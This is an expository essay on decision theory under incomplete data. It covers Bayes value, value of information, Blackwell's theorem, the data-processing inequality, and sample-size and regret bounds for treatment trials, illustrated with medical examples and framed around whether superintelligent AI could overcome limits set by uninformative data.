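# Limits of decision quality when data cannot distinguish between the options

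## Choosing with incomplete data: the basic model

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. For example, a doctor prescribes treatment before the cause of an illness is certain, and a central bank sets interest rates using figures that statisticians will later revise. Such a choice can turn out badly because the decision maker misread evidence that pointed to the right option. It can also do so because the evidence would have looked much the same whichever option was right, in which case better reasoning would have helped little.

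Some commentators hope that very capable AI systems will solve problems from cancer to climate change. A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that the current kind of AI is on a path to outperform people at the large class of decisions that suffer from missing data. To judge that doubt, one has to know how much of the difficulty in a decision comes from the reasoning and how much from the data, and a very small model is enough to separate the two.

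### A doctor, two treatments and a test

An illness comes in two types that a doctor cannot tell apart when choosing a treatment. Type 1 accounts for 60% of patients and type 2 for 40%. Treatment A cures only type 1, and treatment B cures only type 2. The doctor can give each patient only one of them. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0, so the *expected payoff* of a rule for choosing treatments, meaning its average payoff over many patients, is the share of patients it cures.

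The patient's type is the *state*, the unknown fact that determines which option is best. The figures 0.6 and 0.4 are the *prior*, the probabilities given to the states before the doctor sees any evidence about this patient. The *signal*, or data, is whatever the doctor observes before choosing. Dominitz and Manski stress that the decision maker has to specify the list of states in advance. The model therefore excludes any third type of the illness that nobody has thought of.

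Without a test, the doctor's best option is to give everyone A, for an expected payoff of 0.60. A doctor who knew each patient's type would cure everyone, for a payoff of 1.00.

Now there is also a blood test, which comes back positive in 80% of type 1 patients and 30% of type 2 patients. Out of 100 patients, 60 have type 1, and 48 of those test positive and 12 negative. Of the 40 with type 2, 12 test positive and 28 negative. So 48 of the 60 patients who test positive have type 1 (80%), and 28 of the 40 who test negative have type 2 (70%). This is Bayes' rule applied to counts. The rule multiplies each state's prior by the probability of the observed result in that state, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

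There are only four fixed ways to use a test with two results, and it is easy to score all of them.

| Rule | Cures of type 1, per 100 patients | Cures of type 2, per 100 patients | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always give B | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| A after a positive, B after a negative | 48 | 28 | 0.76 |
| B after a positive, A after a negative | 12 | 12 | 0.24 |

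A doctor can also randomise between these rules, but a mixture only averages their scores, so nothing beats 0.76. That number is the *Bayes value* of the problem: the highest expected payoff any decision maker can reach with a given prior and signal. For longer lists of options and states the recipe stays the same. Take each possible result, find the option with the highest expected payoff given that result, and average over the results:

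Bayes value = Σₛ maxₐ Σ_θ P(θ) · P(s | θ) · u(a, θ)

Here θ runs over the states, s over the possible signals and a over the options, and u(a, θ) is the payoff of option a in state θ.

The *value of information* is the rise in expected payoff from seeing a signal before choosing, provided the decision maker uses the signal well. For the blood test, this value is 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16. A perfect test would be worth 0.40.

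### The ceiling and the room below it

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the same ceiling the rational agent benchmark. It bounds the expected performance of any agent restricted to the same signals. Because the bound applies to expected performance, a lucky guesser can beat 0.76 over ten patients, though not on average. A doctor who notices something the test does not measure, such as a rash that only type 2 produces, has a richer signal and therefore a higher ceiling. When an expert seems to beat the Bayes value, the most likely explanation is that the calculation left out some of the expert's data.

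A decision maker's *headroom* is the gap between its present performance and the Bayes value for its data. A doctor who ignores the test and gives everyone A scores 0.60 and has a headroom of 0.16. Another doctor reads the probabilities correctly but matches them, giving A to 80% of the positives and B to 70% of the negatives, and scores only 0.64. A doctor who has the meaning of the results backwards scores 0.24, well below the doctor who ignores the test. Better reasoning can raise each doctor's score to 0.76, but only better data can raise it further, because the remaining 0.24 consists of patients whose test results resemble those of the other type.

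*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates the causes of headroom by calculating what a perfect reasoner could achieve if it saw only the decision maker's choices and knew how those choices relate to the states. An observer who always did the opposite of the doctor who reads the test backwards would score 0.76, so that doctor has extracted all the information but misused it. Wu and colleagues call this optimisation loss. The choices of the doctor who always gives A contain no information about the patients, so all of that doctor's shortfall is belief loss, a failure to tell different evidence apart.

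The same paper also considers the decision whether to salt a parking lot overnight. Failing to salt before a freeze costs 100, and salting needlessly costs 10. The expected low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing on a given night is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, at an average cost of 7.96. If a chart shows the uncertainty, a perfect reader salts on the two riskier kinds of night, which lowers the average cost to 5.69. If the chart shows only the expected low, even a perfect reader can't do better than 7.96, because the expected low is the same every night.

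People who interpret medical tests could often do much better with the data they already have. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care. For one question, respondents estimated the chance that a person with a positive test result has a disease, given that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test catches every case but also comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and only one true positive.

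The clinical cases in that survey show more clearly where the reasoning fails. For a patient with signs of pneumonia, the respondents adjusted their estimates by about the right factor after a negative chest X-ray. But they had started from a median of 80%, where the published evidence supports 25% to 42%, so they ended at 50% instead of 10% to 19%. After a positive X-ray, 99.6% of them would have prescribed antibiotics, and 72.5% still would have after a negative one, so for most of them the X-ray did not affect the prescription. The same error can occur in the two-treatment example. A doctor who wrongly believes that 90% of patients have type 1 will still put type 1 at 72% after a negative result. This doctor gives everyone A and scores 0.60, despite having a good test.

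AI systems have closed much of this kind of gap. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same survey, running each case 100 times. The model's median answer to the 1-in-1,000 question was the correct 2%. It did worse on some cases where it had to supply the starting probability itself. For a man with bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection, it estimated a 26% chance of a urinary tract infection before testing, against a reference range of 0% to 1%. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer language models on invented protein classes, with a stated prior and known rules linking classes to measurements. Models that answered without a reasoning phase generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the updated probabilities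 exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. On a fully specified problem such as the two treatments, a model like that should score 0.76, and so should any successor, however capable.

The ceiling is easy to compute here only because the example supplies the probabilities. The Bayes value is defined for an idealised agent who knows the process that generates the data, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes variants in which the agent has only an approximation, learned for instance from labelled examples. Guo and colleagues warn that when the ceiling is estimated from records with signals as rich as X-ray images, a naive estimate can overfit and produce a spuriously perfect benchmark, so they group similar signals before calculating. For a decision about whether to biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays, this gave a value of information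 of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best choice without any patient data would earn.

### An informative test with no value

Suppose the clinic can afford only a cheaper test, which is positive in 55% of type 1 patients and 45% of type 2 patients. The test carries some information, since a positive result raises the probability of type 1 from 60% to about 65% and a negative result lowers it to about 55%. But type 1 remains more likely after either result, so A is still the better choice. The Bayes value with this test is 0.60, the same as with no test, so the value of information is zero. A doctor who followed the results, giving A after every positive and B after every negative, would cure 33 type 1 patients and 22 type 2 patients out of 100, for a value of 0.55 instead of the 0.60 from giving everyone A.

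A negative result changes the choice from A only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely in type 2 as in type 1, because type 1 starts out 1.5 times as common. A negative result on the better test is 3.5 times as likely in type 2 (70% against 20%), so it changes the choice, but on the weak test it is only about 1.2 times as likely (55% against 45%), so A remains the choice.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value if and only if, after some possible result, at least one option that was optimal under the prior stops being optimal. The value of a test therefore depends on the prior and the available options as well as on the test itself. If the two types were equally common, the doctor would be indifferent between A and B, even the slightest evidence would decide the choice, and the same weak test would be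 worth 0.05. Compromise options have the opposite effect, making the choice less sensitive to evidence. In an example from the same paper, one option yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, another yields nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second, and a third yields 2 in both. The third option is best whenever the probability of the second state is between one third and four fifths, so someone who starts at one half can learn a good deal without having any reason to choose differently.

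Repeating a good test may not improve a decision. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets an exercise with two equally likely states and a test that is right 75% of the time. The first run raises the expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.75, but a second, independent run does not raise it further. If the second result agrees with the first, the choice stays the same. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and leave the chooser indifferent.

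Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, examined Xpert, a molecular test for tuberculosis, in HIV-positive patients in Uganda whose sputum had shown no bacteria under the microscope. The test misses 39% of cases in this group, so a negative result is weak evidence. Treatment is worth starting once the probability of tuberculosis passes a threshold, for which they use 12%, a figure calculated for Rwanda. A typical patient in the group has a 17% probability of tuberculosis before the test. A negative result lowers that to about 7%, below the threshold, so the test can change the decision. A patient who starts at 40% would still be at about 21% after a negative result, so the doctor should treat regardless. Decroo and colleagues argue that testing for tuberculosis serves no purpose when the starting probability is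 above 28%, although Xpert may still be worth running to detect resistance to the drug rifampicin, which is a different decision.

A decision maker therefore needs to tell states apart only where the difference changes the choice. Suppose type 1 has two subtypes and A cures both. A test that distinguishes the subtypes has no value to the doctor, while a test that separates type 2 from both subtypes is as valuable as complete knowledge. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) makes the same observation about three states and two actions.

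The data also don't need to distinguish between options with equal payoffs, and distinguishing between options with nearly equal payoffs helps little. If the wrong treatment worked in 95% of cases instead of never, giving everyone A would score 0.98, and a perfect test would add just 0.02. A decision-maker can therefore know nothing about the state and still lose very little. Losses are large when the payoffs differ a lot between states but the signal is nearly the same.

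### How signals fall short

Signals fail to separate such states for several reasons. The least serious is having too few noisy observations. The 80/30 blood test errs often, but if its errors are independent across runs, repeating it enough times will identify the type with near certainty.

Repeating observations does not help when they are of the wrong kind. If both types cause the same fever, a million temperature readings will not tell them apart. Economists call this an identification problem, and it can be inherent in a situation. For example, Dominitz and Manski point out that nobody can observe how a patient who received A would have fared under B.

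In chaotic systems such as the weather, the relevant measurements may be available but inadequate. Differences too small for any instrument to detect grow until they determine the outcome, so today's readings are consistent with many different futures.

The last source of failure is an opponent, who, unlike an illness, can react to what the decision-maker infers. A rival in a game, a market or a war may hide the state on purpose, or may choose at random at the last moment, in which case no one can detect the choice beforehand because it has not yet been made.

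## Why analysis cannot add information to a signal

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem stating that nothing computed from a signal alone can contain more information about the state than the signal itself. For example, a doctor with an unreliable blood test might feed the results into a statistical model or ask a more skilled colleague to interpret them. Either could help if the doctor has been misreading the results, but neither can raise the expected payoff above the Bayes value.

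Suppose a program receives a patient's test result and no other information about the patient. Two patients who tested positive give the program the same input, even if one has type 1 and the other type 2. A deterministic program produces the same output for both. If the program uses random numbers, those numbers are unrelated to the patient, so every output has the same probability for both patients. The output can therefore depend on the type only through the test result, and a doctor who already knows the result learns nothing more about the type from the output.

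The inequality for decisions follows from an even simpler argument. A doctor who has the original result can run the program and then choose a treatment by any rule that a doctor with only the output could use. So the best rule for the original result is at least as good as the best rule for the output. *Beyond Blackwell*, a 2026 paper, gives an abstract version of this argument that uses neither probability distributions nor expectations.

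Processing can create information in the sense of making data less predictable. A program that appends random digits to every test result does this, but the digits have nothing to do with the patients. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts the limit on processing this way: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

### A laboratory that makes mistakes

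Suppose the laboratory runs the same blood test as before but reports the wrong result 20% of the time, regardless of the patient's type. Type 1 patients get a positive report if they test positive and the laboratory reports it correctly (80% × 80% = 64%), or if they test negative and the laboratory reports it incorrectly (20% × 20% = 4%). Their rate of positive reports is therefore 68%, and the same calculation for type 2 patients gives 30% × 80% + 70% × 20% = 38%.

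Out of 100 patients, 40.8 on average have type 1 and a positive report, and 24.8 have type 2 and a negative report. The best rule is still to give A after a positive report and B after a negative one, but the Bayes value falls from 0.76 to 0.656. If the laboratory got a third of its reports wrong, the doctor would do best to ignore them and give everyone A.

A statistician who knows the error rate can correct for it on average. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong and 56% of reports are positive, then about 60% of the true results were positive. But this doesn't reveal which reports are wrong. To restore the original signal, a program would have to turn each positive report into a positive result with a probability of 133% and into a negative one with a probability of −33%, which is impossible.

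### Blackwell's theorem

The laboratory's report is a *garbling* of the test result: a signal made from another signal by adding noise or discarding detail, without looking at the state again. In symbols:

P′(r | θ) = Σₛ M(r | s) · P(s | θ)

Here P(s | θ) is the probability of test result s in state θ, and M(r | s) is the probability that the laboratory reports r when the result is s. M does not depend on θ. If the laboratory made more mistakes with type 2 samples, its reports would not be a garbling in this sense, because the mistakes would carry information about the type.

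The statistician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as useful as another to every decision maker, whatever their prior, options and payoffs, if and only if the second signal is a garbling of the first. This result is known as *Blackwell's theorem*.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never better than the original signal. He also proved the converse for two states, but did not know whether it held for more. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many possible results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction. The 1951 paper also shows that the ranking of signals is the same whether people judge a rule by its average loss or, more cautiously, by its loss in the worst state.

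One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose Dr Adams has the original test results and Dr Brown has only the laboratory's noisy reports. Adams can use a random number generator to corrupt 20% of the results and then follow Brown's rule. In each state, Adams then gives each treatment as often as Brown does, so their expected payoffs are equal, whatever the prior and whatever a cure is worth. Adams may do better by leaving the results alone, but never has to do worse. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that one can therefore choose between the two signals without knowing the payoffs.

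The converse is that if signal Y is not a garbling of signal X, then Y is better than X for some decision. It is harder to prove, but Liang gives a short geometric proof.

Any way of behaving can be described as a table that lists the probability of choosing each option in each state. The set of tables that someone who sees X could produce is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, because a person can always choose at random which of two rules to follow. The set also includes its boundary.

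Now let the options be the possible results of Y, so the task is to name one. Someone who sees Y can name the result they see, and the table for this behaviour is the table of Y's own probabilities. Nobody who sees only X can produce that table, because a rule that did so would generate Y from X, making Y a garbling of X, contrary to assumption. The table for Y therefore lies outside the convex set.

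Some flat surface (a *hyperplane*, which in two dimensions is a line) always separates such a set from a point outside it. The surface's equation has one coefficient for each combination of option and state. If these coefficients, with the signs chosen correctly, are used as the payoffs and the states are equally likely, the table for Y has a strictly higher expected payoff than any table that X allows, so anyone who faces this decision should prefer Y. The decision may be very artificial, since the proof shows only that it exists.

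A garbling of a signal is never better than the original, but it can be just as good for a particular objective. In Liang's exercise with the repeated test, for example, forgetting the second result is a garbling that does not make the decision worse. Paxton (2026) therefore overstates the theorem in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* by writing that if an AI's picture of the world is a garbled version of reality, its decisions will fall short of the best possible, whatever its goal.

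### Signals with no overall ranking

For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's order is therefore *partial*. It does not rank these pairs, because each signal is better than the other for some decisions.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes such a pair in an exercise. In medical terms, half of all patients have a disease, and there are two tests for it. The sensitive test is positive for every sick patient and half of the healthy ones. The specific test is positive for half of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones.

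Suppose first that the treatment is mild enough to be worth giving whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. Without a test, the doctor should treat everyone. A negative result on the sensitive test rules out the disease, so the doctor can spare those patients the treatment. After a negative result on the specific test, the probability of disease is still one third, so the doctor should treat everyone anyway and the test is worthless.

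Now suppose the treatment is risky and worth giving only when the probability of disease is above 60%. A positive result on the specific test makes the disease certain, while a positive result on the sensitive test raises its probability only to two thirds. For this decision, the specific test is worth twice as much as the sensitive one.

Measuring the amount of information isn't enough to determine which test is better. *Mutual information* is a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and the two tests have exactly the same mutual information with the disease. Rauh and colleagues constructed a case with three states in which a decision-maker has an expected payoff of 3/8 using the signal with more mutual information and 1/2 using the signal with less. Much of the extra information concerns a state in which every option has a payoff of zero.

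Blackwell found that, with two possible states, one yes/no test is at least as good as another for everyone if its results move the probability at least as far in both directions. The original blood test leaves the probability of type 1 at either 80% or 30%, while the laboratory's noisy reports leave it at about 73% or 44%, so the original is better for every purpose. The sensitive test leaves the probability of disease at 67% or 0%, and the specific test leaves it at 100% or 33%, so neither is better for every purpose.

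Blackwell applied this check to a problem in survey design. A researcher knows how common each of two traits is and wants to know whether they occur independently or are linked to a specific degree. The researcher can sample from any of four groups, which are the people with the first trait, those without it, those with the second trait, and those without it. If 5% of people have the first trait and 30% have the second, people with the first trait are the best group to sample, whatever the researcher plans to do with the answer. The rarest of the four groups is always the best. In this example, people without the first trait are the worst group, and the other two fall in between, with neither better than the other for every purpose.

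Rankings of tests are more fragile when there are more states. Blackwell gives the example of a yes/no test with positive rates of 0%, 50% and 100% in three states. Whenever this test outranks another yes/no test, an arbitrarily small change to the other test's rates can undo the ranking.

### The ceiling for two equally likely states

If there are two equally likely states, and a correct choice pays 1 and a wrong one 0, a single number determines the Bayes value. After each result s, the best choice is the one that suits the state in which s is more probable. The overall chance of choosing correctly is therefore:

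½ Σₛ max(P(s | 1), P(s | 2))

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them. Across all the results, the averages add up to 1, because each state's probabilities do. This leaves:

Best chance of choosing correctly = (1 + D) / 2, where D = ½ Σₛ |P(s | 1) − P(s | 2)|

D is the *total variation distance* between the signal's distributions in the two states. It is 0 if every result is equally probable in both states, and 1 if no result can occur in both. *Adaptive detection of Rabi signals under composite hypotheses* (2026) shows that for a yes/no test, D is the difference between the positive rates in the two states.

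| Signal | Positive rate, type 1 | Positive rate, type 2 | Total variation distance | Best chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original blood test | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 75% |
| Same test with 20% laboratory errors | 68% | 38% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Cheaper test | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 55% |
| Test with equal positive rates | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

These figures apply to any reasoner. At a total variation distance of zero, even a superintelligence would do no better than a coin toss. Processing the data cannot increase the distance, because the data-processing inequality also has a version for total variation, which QuantEcon's lecture gives.

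Researchers can use the formula to prove that two things are almost impossible to tell apart. *Provably Reliable Large-Scale Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2022) applies it to a fast, approximate method of generating random functions. If the total variation distance between the approximate method and the exact one is at most 0.02, nobody who examines a sample can guess which method produced it with more than 51% accuracy.

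A related limit holds even when nobody knows how common the states are. Any rule for choosing between two states has an error rate for each state, and the two rates must add up to at least 1 − D. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects to total variation distance. With the original blood test, a doctor who follows the results makes the wrong choice for 20% of type 1 patients and 30% of type 2 patients. Other rules can lower one of these rates, but none can bring the sum below 50%.

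When the states have known but unequal probabilities, the formula needs a small change. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) multiplies each state's probabilities by its prior before taking the differences. With 60% type 1 and 40% type 2, the differences for the original test are |0.48 − 0.12| = 0.36 and |0.12 − 0.28| = 0.16. Half their sum is 0.26, and adding 0.5 gives 0.76, as before.

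### What the theorem assumes

These results assume that the decision maker has a fixed signal and a fixed list of options, knows the model (the prior and the probability of each result in each state), and can compute without using time or other resources. Real agents often have incomplete knowledge of the model and need time or other resources to compute, but they can sometimes change the signal or the list of options.

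Blackwell's theorem ignores the effort that computation takes in practice, so under the theorem a laboratory report in a breakable code is as valuable as the same report in plain English. A doctor who can't break the code can't use the report until somebody deciphers it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes more generally that classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and that computation can increase the information a limited observer can use. Such analysis moves a real agent closer to the Bayes value but does not raise that value.

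Knowing the model matters just as much. The doctor who reads the blood test backwards scores 0.24 with the original results and 0.344 with the laboratory's noisy reports, because the noise makes a harmful rule less harmful. So a more informative signal is guaranteed to be at least as good only for someone who uses it correctly. An agent can improve its model by studying how the test performed on earlier patients. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the agent is then using data beyond this patient's result.

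Better reasoning can also produce new options. If the illness progresses slowly, a doctor might realise that everyone can start on A and those who don't recover can switch to B. If the delay does no harm, this cures every patient without a blood test. The theorem's ranking of signals holds for any list of options, but the Bayes value depends on the list. Restrictions on how people may decide can lower that value. *Beyond Blackwell* describes a case involving *equalized odds*, a fairness requirement that error rates be the same across groups. In that case, the only rules that meet the requirement ignore the data, so the signal becomes worthless.

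Finally, an agent can often change the signal itself, by running another test or by intervening before the measurement. (In games this can backfire, because opponents may react to what a player learns.) Rauh and colleagues give an example of an instrument that always reports one state correctly but gets the other wrong 10% of the time. Swapping the two states before they reach the instrument, so that the errors affect the other state, raises the expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45, which no analysis of the instrument's original output could achieve.

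## How many observations it takes to separate close options

A randomized trial with enough patients will show which of two treatments works better, because each additional patient increases the total variation distance between the distribution of data expected if the first is better and the one expected if the second is better. The number of patients required depends mainly on the difference in effectiveness between the treatments, and it rises steeply as that difference shrinks.

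### The inverse-square law

Suppose doctors give treatment A to n patients and treatment B to n others, then compare the shares cured. Each share varies by chance, with a typical error (the *standard error*) of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single outcome (0.5 for a treatment that cures half of its patients). The difference between the two shares has a standard error of s√(2/n). This error halves when n quadruples, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many patients to detect with the same reliability.

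Trial designers usually set two requirements. If the treatments are equally good, the trial should report a difference only 5% of the time (*5% significance*). If the true difference is as large as the designers assume, the trial should detect it 80% of the time (*80% power*). The first requirement means disregarding any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To meet the second, the true difference Δ has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

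n = 2 × 2.8² × s² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 s² / Δ²

For success rates near 50%, this comes to about 390 patients per treatment for a ten-point difference, 1,570 for five points, 39,000 for one point and 3.9 million for a tenth of a point. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) gives a slightly more exact formula with the same Δ² in the denominator. The paper applies it to one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and need about a fifth fewer patients.

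### A limit on every method of analysis

These figures are for one conventional test, and a better analysis might conceivably need far fewer patients. The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed a way to find out how far the number could be reduced.

Take two equally likely states. In the first, A cures 50.5% of patients and B cures 49.5%, and in the second the rates are the other way round. Choosing the wrong treatment loses Δ, here one percentage point. By the formula for two equally likely states, any rule chooses wrongly with a probability of at least (1 − D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the complete data sets that the two states would produce. The expected loss averaged over the two states is therefore at least Δ times that probability, and the loss in the worse state cannot be below the average:

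Worst-case expected loss ≥ (Δ/2)(1 − D)

This is *Le Cam's two-point bound*, and it holds for every algorithm. The general version in lecture slides from Stanford (2021) requires only that the losses in the two states add up to at least Δ for every action.

To use the bound, we need to know how fast D grows with the number of patients. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how strongly an observation favours the true state over the other on average, and it adds up across independent observations. For two close states, it is proportional to the square of the difference between them. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this classical result in its own two-point argument. Halving the difference therefore cuts the evidence from each patient to a quarter, which gives the inverse-square law again without assuming a particular test.

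Pinsker's inequality, which Scarlett's *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* lists among the standard tools, shows that D is at most the square root of half the total divergence, or about Δ√(2n) in this example. With 100 patients per treatment and a one-point gap, D is at most 0.14, so no analysis can identify the better treatment more than 57% of the time. Choosing the treatment with more cures succeeds about 56% of the time, which is the best any rule can do in this symmetrical example. The 57% limit is slightly higher because Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on D, not its exact value.

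### What adaptive sampling saves

An experimenter who looks at the results as they arrive can stop early, or stop giving patients a treatment that is clearly doing badly. Researchers call the problem of finding the best of several options by sampling them *best-arm identification*, after the "arms" of slot machines. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved lower bounds for any algorithm that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the true averages are. For two options with normally distributed outcomes and the same standard deviation s, the expected total number of observations is at least:

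(8s² / Δ²) × ln(1 / (2.4δ))

The proof resembles Le Cam's. It compares the original situation with one in which both averages have moved to the midpoint between them, and then slightly further, so that their order is reversed. A reliable algorithm has to pick A with probability at least 1 − δ in the first situation and at most δ in the second, so the data in the two must differ enough to make this possible. The inequality behind the proof involves the expected number of observations from each option, and it holds however the algorithm collects them.

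With s = 0.5 and a 5% error rate, the minimum is about 420 observations in total for a ten-point gap and 42,400 for a one-point gap. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the conventional trial, because the algorithm isn't given the gap in advance and has to keep its error rate below 5% for smaller gaps too.

Stopping an experiment early saves the most observations when the experimenter already knows the two averages but not which option has which. In that case, at small error rates, Abraham Wald's sequential test needs on average about a quarter as many observations as a test of fixed size. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for normally distributed outcomes, this saving disappears when the averages are unknown. Stopping early is still useful, because nobody has to guess the gap between the averages beforehand and the experiment ends quickly if the gap is large. If one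 option's outcomes vary more than the other's, sampling it more often can also help, but this reduces the total number of observations by at most half.

Unequal sampling reduces the number of patients needed by more when there are many options. Suppose the best of ten treatments cures 50% of patients, the runner-up 49% and the other eight 40%. Each of the eight needs only a hundredth as many patients as each of the top two, because its gap from the best is ten times the runner-up's. With normally distributed outcomes, s = 0.5 and a 5% error rate, the lower bound is about 22,000 patients, against 106,000 if every treatment gets the same number. But about 21,000 of the 22,000 go to the top two, and every sampling scheme that guarantees the error rate needs at least about that many for them. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives a tighter bound and an algorithm,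 Track-and-Stop, that reaches it as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

### Why confusing close options usually costs little

Options that are hard to separate usually differ little in payoff. An option's *regret* is the difference between its payoff and that of the best option in the true state. If a doctor chooses the treatment with the better average in a trial, the expected regret is the true gap between the treatments multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse one. The table shows the expected regret for 100 patients per treatment and a standard deviation of 0.5.

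| Gap between success rates | Chance of choosing the worse treatment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 0.44 points |
| 3 points | 34% | 1.01 points |
| 5 points | 24% | 1.20 points |
| 10 points | 8% | 0.79 points |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 0.05 points |

As the gap between the options widens, each mistake loses more but mistakes become rarer. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, give the error probability as Φ(−x), where x is the gap measured in standard errors and Φ(−x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than x standard deviations below its mean. Expected regret is therefore the standard error times x·Φ(−x). The factor x·Φ(−x) peaks at about 0.17, when the gap is three quarters of a standard error. Since the standard error is s√(2/n), the expected regret never exceeds about 0.24 s/√n.

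In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, Manski and Tetenov (2020) calculated exactly how much is lost, for yes-or-no outcomes, by choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate. This loss, called regret, is the average reduction in success rate from sometimes choosing the worse treatment. With 100 patients per treatment, it is at most 1.2 percentage points, which occurs when the true success rates are 52.7% and 47.3%. With 10,000 patients per treatment, the maximum is 0.12 points. They also cite a 2009 proof by the economist Jörg Stoye that, for such outcomes and groups of equal size, no other rule has a lower worst-case regret. Better reasoning can't improve on that guarantee without other information.

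Making a good choice can take far less data than establishing which option is better. In their 2015 paper, Manski and Tetenov calculate that 145 patients per treatment are enough to keep expected regret within one percentage point, whatever the true success rates. Detecting a difference of one percentage point with the conventional test takes 39,000.

Requiring statistical significance is a poor rule for choosing between treatments. Manski and Tetenov considered a trial the size of an early COVID-19 study, with 100 patients on standard care and 99 on a new treatment. If the true death rates were 25% and 20%, doctors who adopted the new treatment only after a statistically significant result would adopt it after 13% of such trials. Doctors who chose whichever treatment had the lower death rate in the trial would adopt it after 79%. With 100 patients per treatment, the significance rule has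 a worst-case regret (the largest expected loss compared with always choosing the better treatment) of 7.1 percentage points, about six times that of the simpler rule. Doctors could therefore avoid most of that loss by switching rules, without collecting more data.

The significance rule protects patients from new treatments that looked better in a trial only by chance, which is valuable where standard care has a good record. Manski and Tetenov argue that this was a weak reason to use the rule for COVID-19, because trials had not yet established that standard care worked well.

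### Choices repeated many times

A regret of one point is small for one patient but large for a health system. Kawato and Sakaguchi study an organisation that tests two options on part of a population and then gives everyone else the option with the better average. Total regret comes from the half of the test group that gets the worse option, and from the rest of the population if the worse option has the better average in the test.

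Suppose one million patients need treatment and the success rates of two treatments differ by one percentage point. A test with 100 patients per treatment leaves a 44% chance of choosing the worse one, and the expected total is about 4,440 avoidable failures. With 39,000 patients per treatment, the expected total falls to about 414, with about 390 during the test and 24 afterwards. When a small gap matters because many patients need treatment, there are also enough patients to measure it.

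In a small population, nobody can reliably learn which of two close treatments is better before most of the patients need one. Kawato and Sakaguchi show, using a normal approximation, that with two options it is never worth testing more than a third of the population, whatever the gap between the options or the noise in the data. In a population of 1,000, a test of that size identifies the better of two treatments whose cure rates differ by one percentage point only about 57% of the time. Choosing the worse treatment would lose at most ten cures.

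### Rare catastrophes

Expected regret can also be large when the options differ only in how often a terrible failure happens. If one such failure does as much harm as 100,000 ordinary ones, a difference of 1 in 1,000 in its frequency outweighs any difference in ordinary success rates. But most trials of modest size will contain no such failure under either option.

If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the risk after n trials without the event. Any higher risk would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

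*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital short of heart-monitored beds that moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the risk, which would be alarming for patients without monitors. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients given the painkiller developed liver problems, the upper limit would be 2.4 per 1,000.

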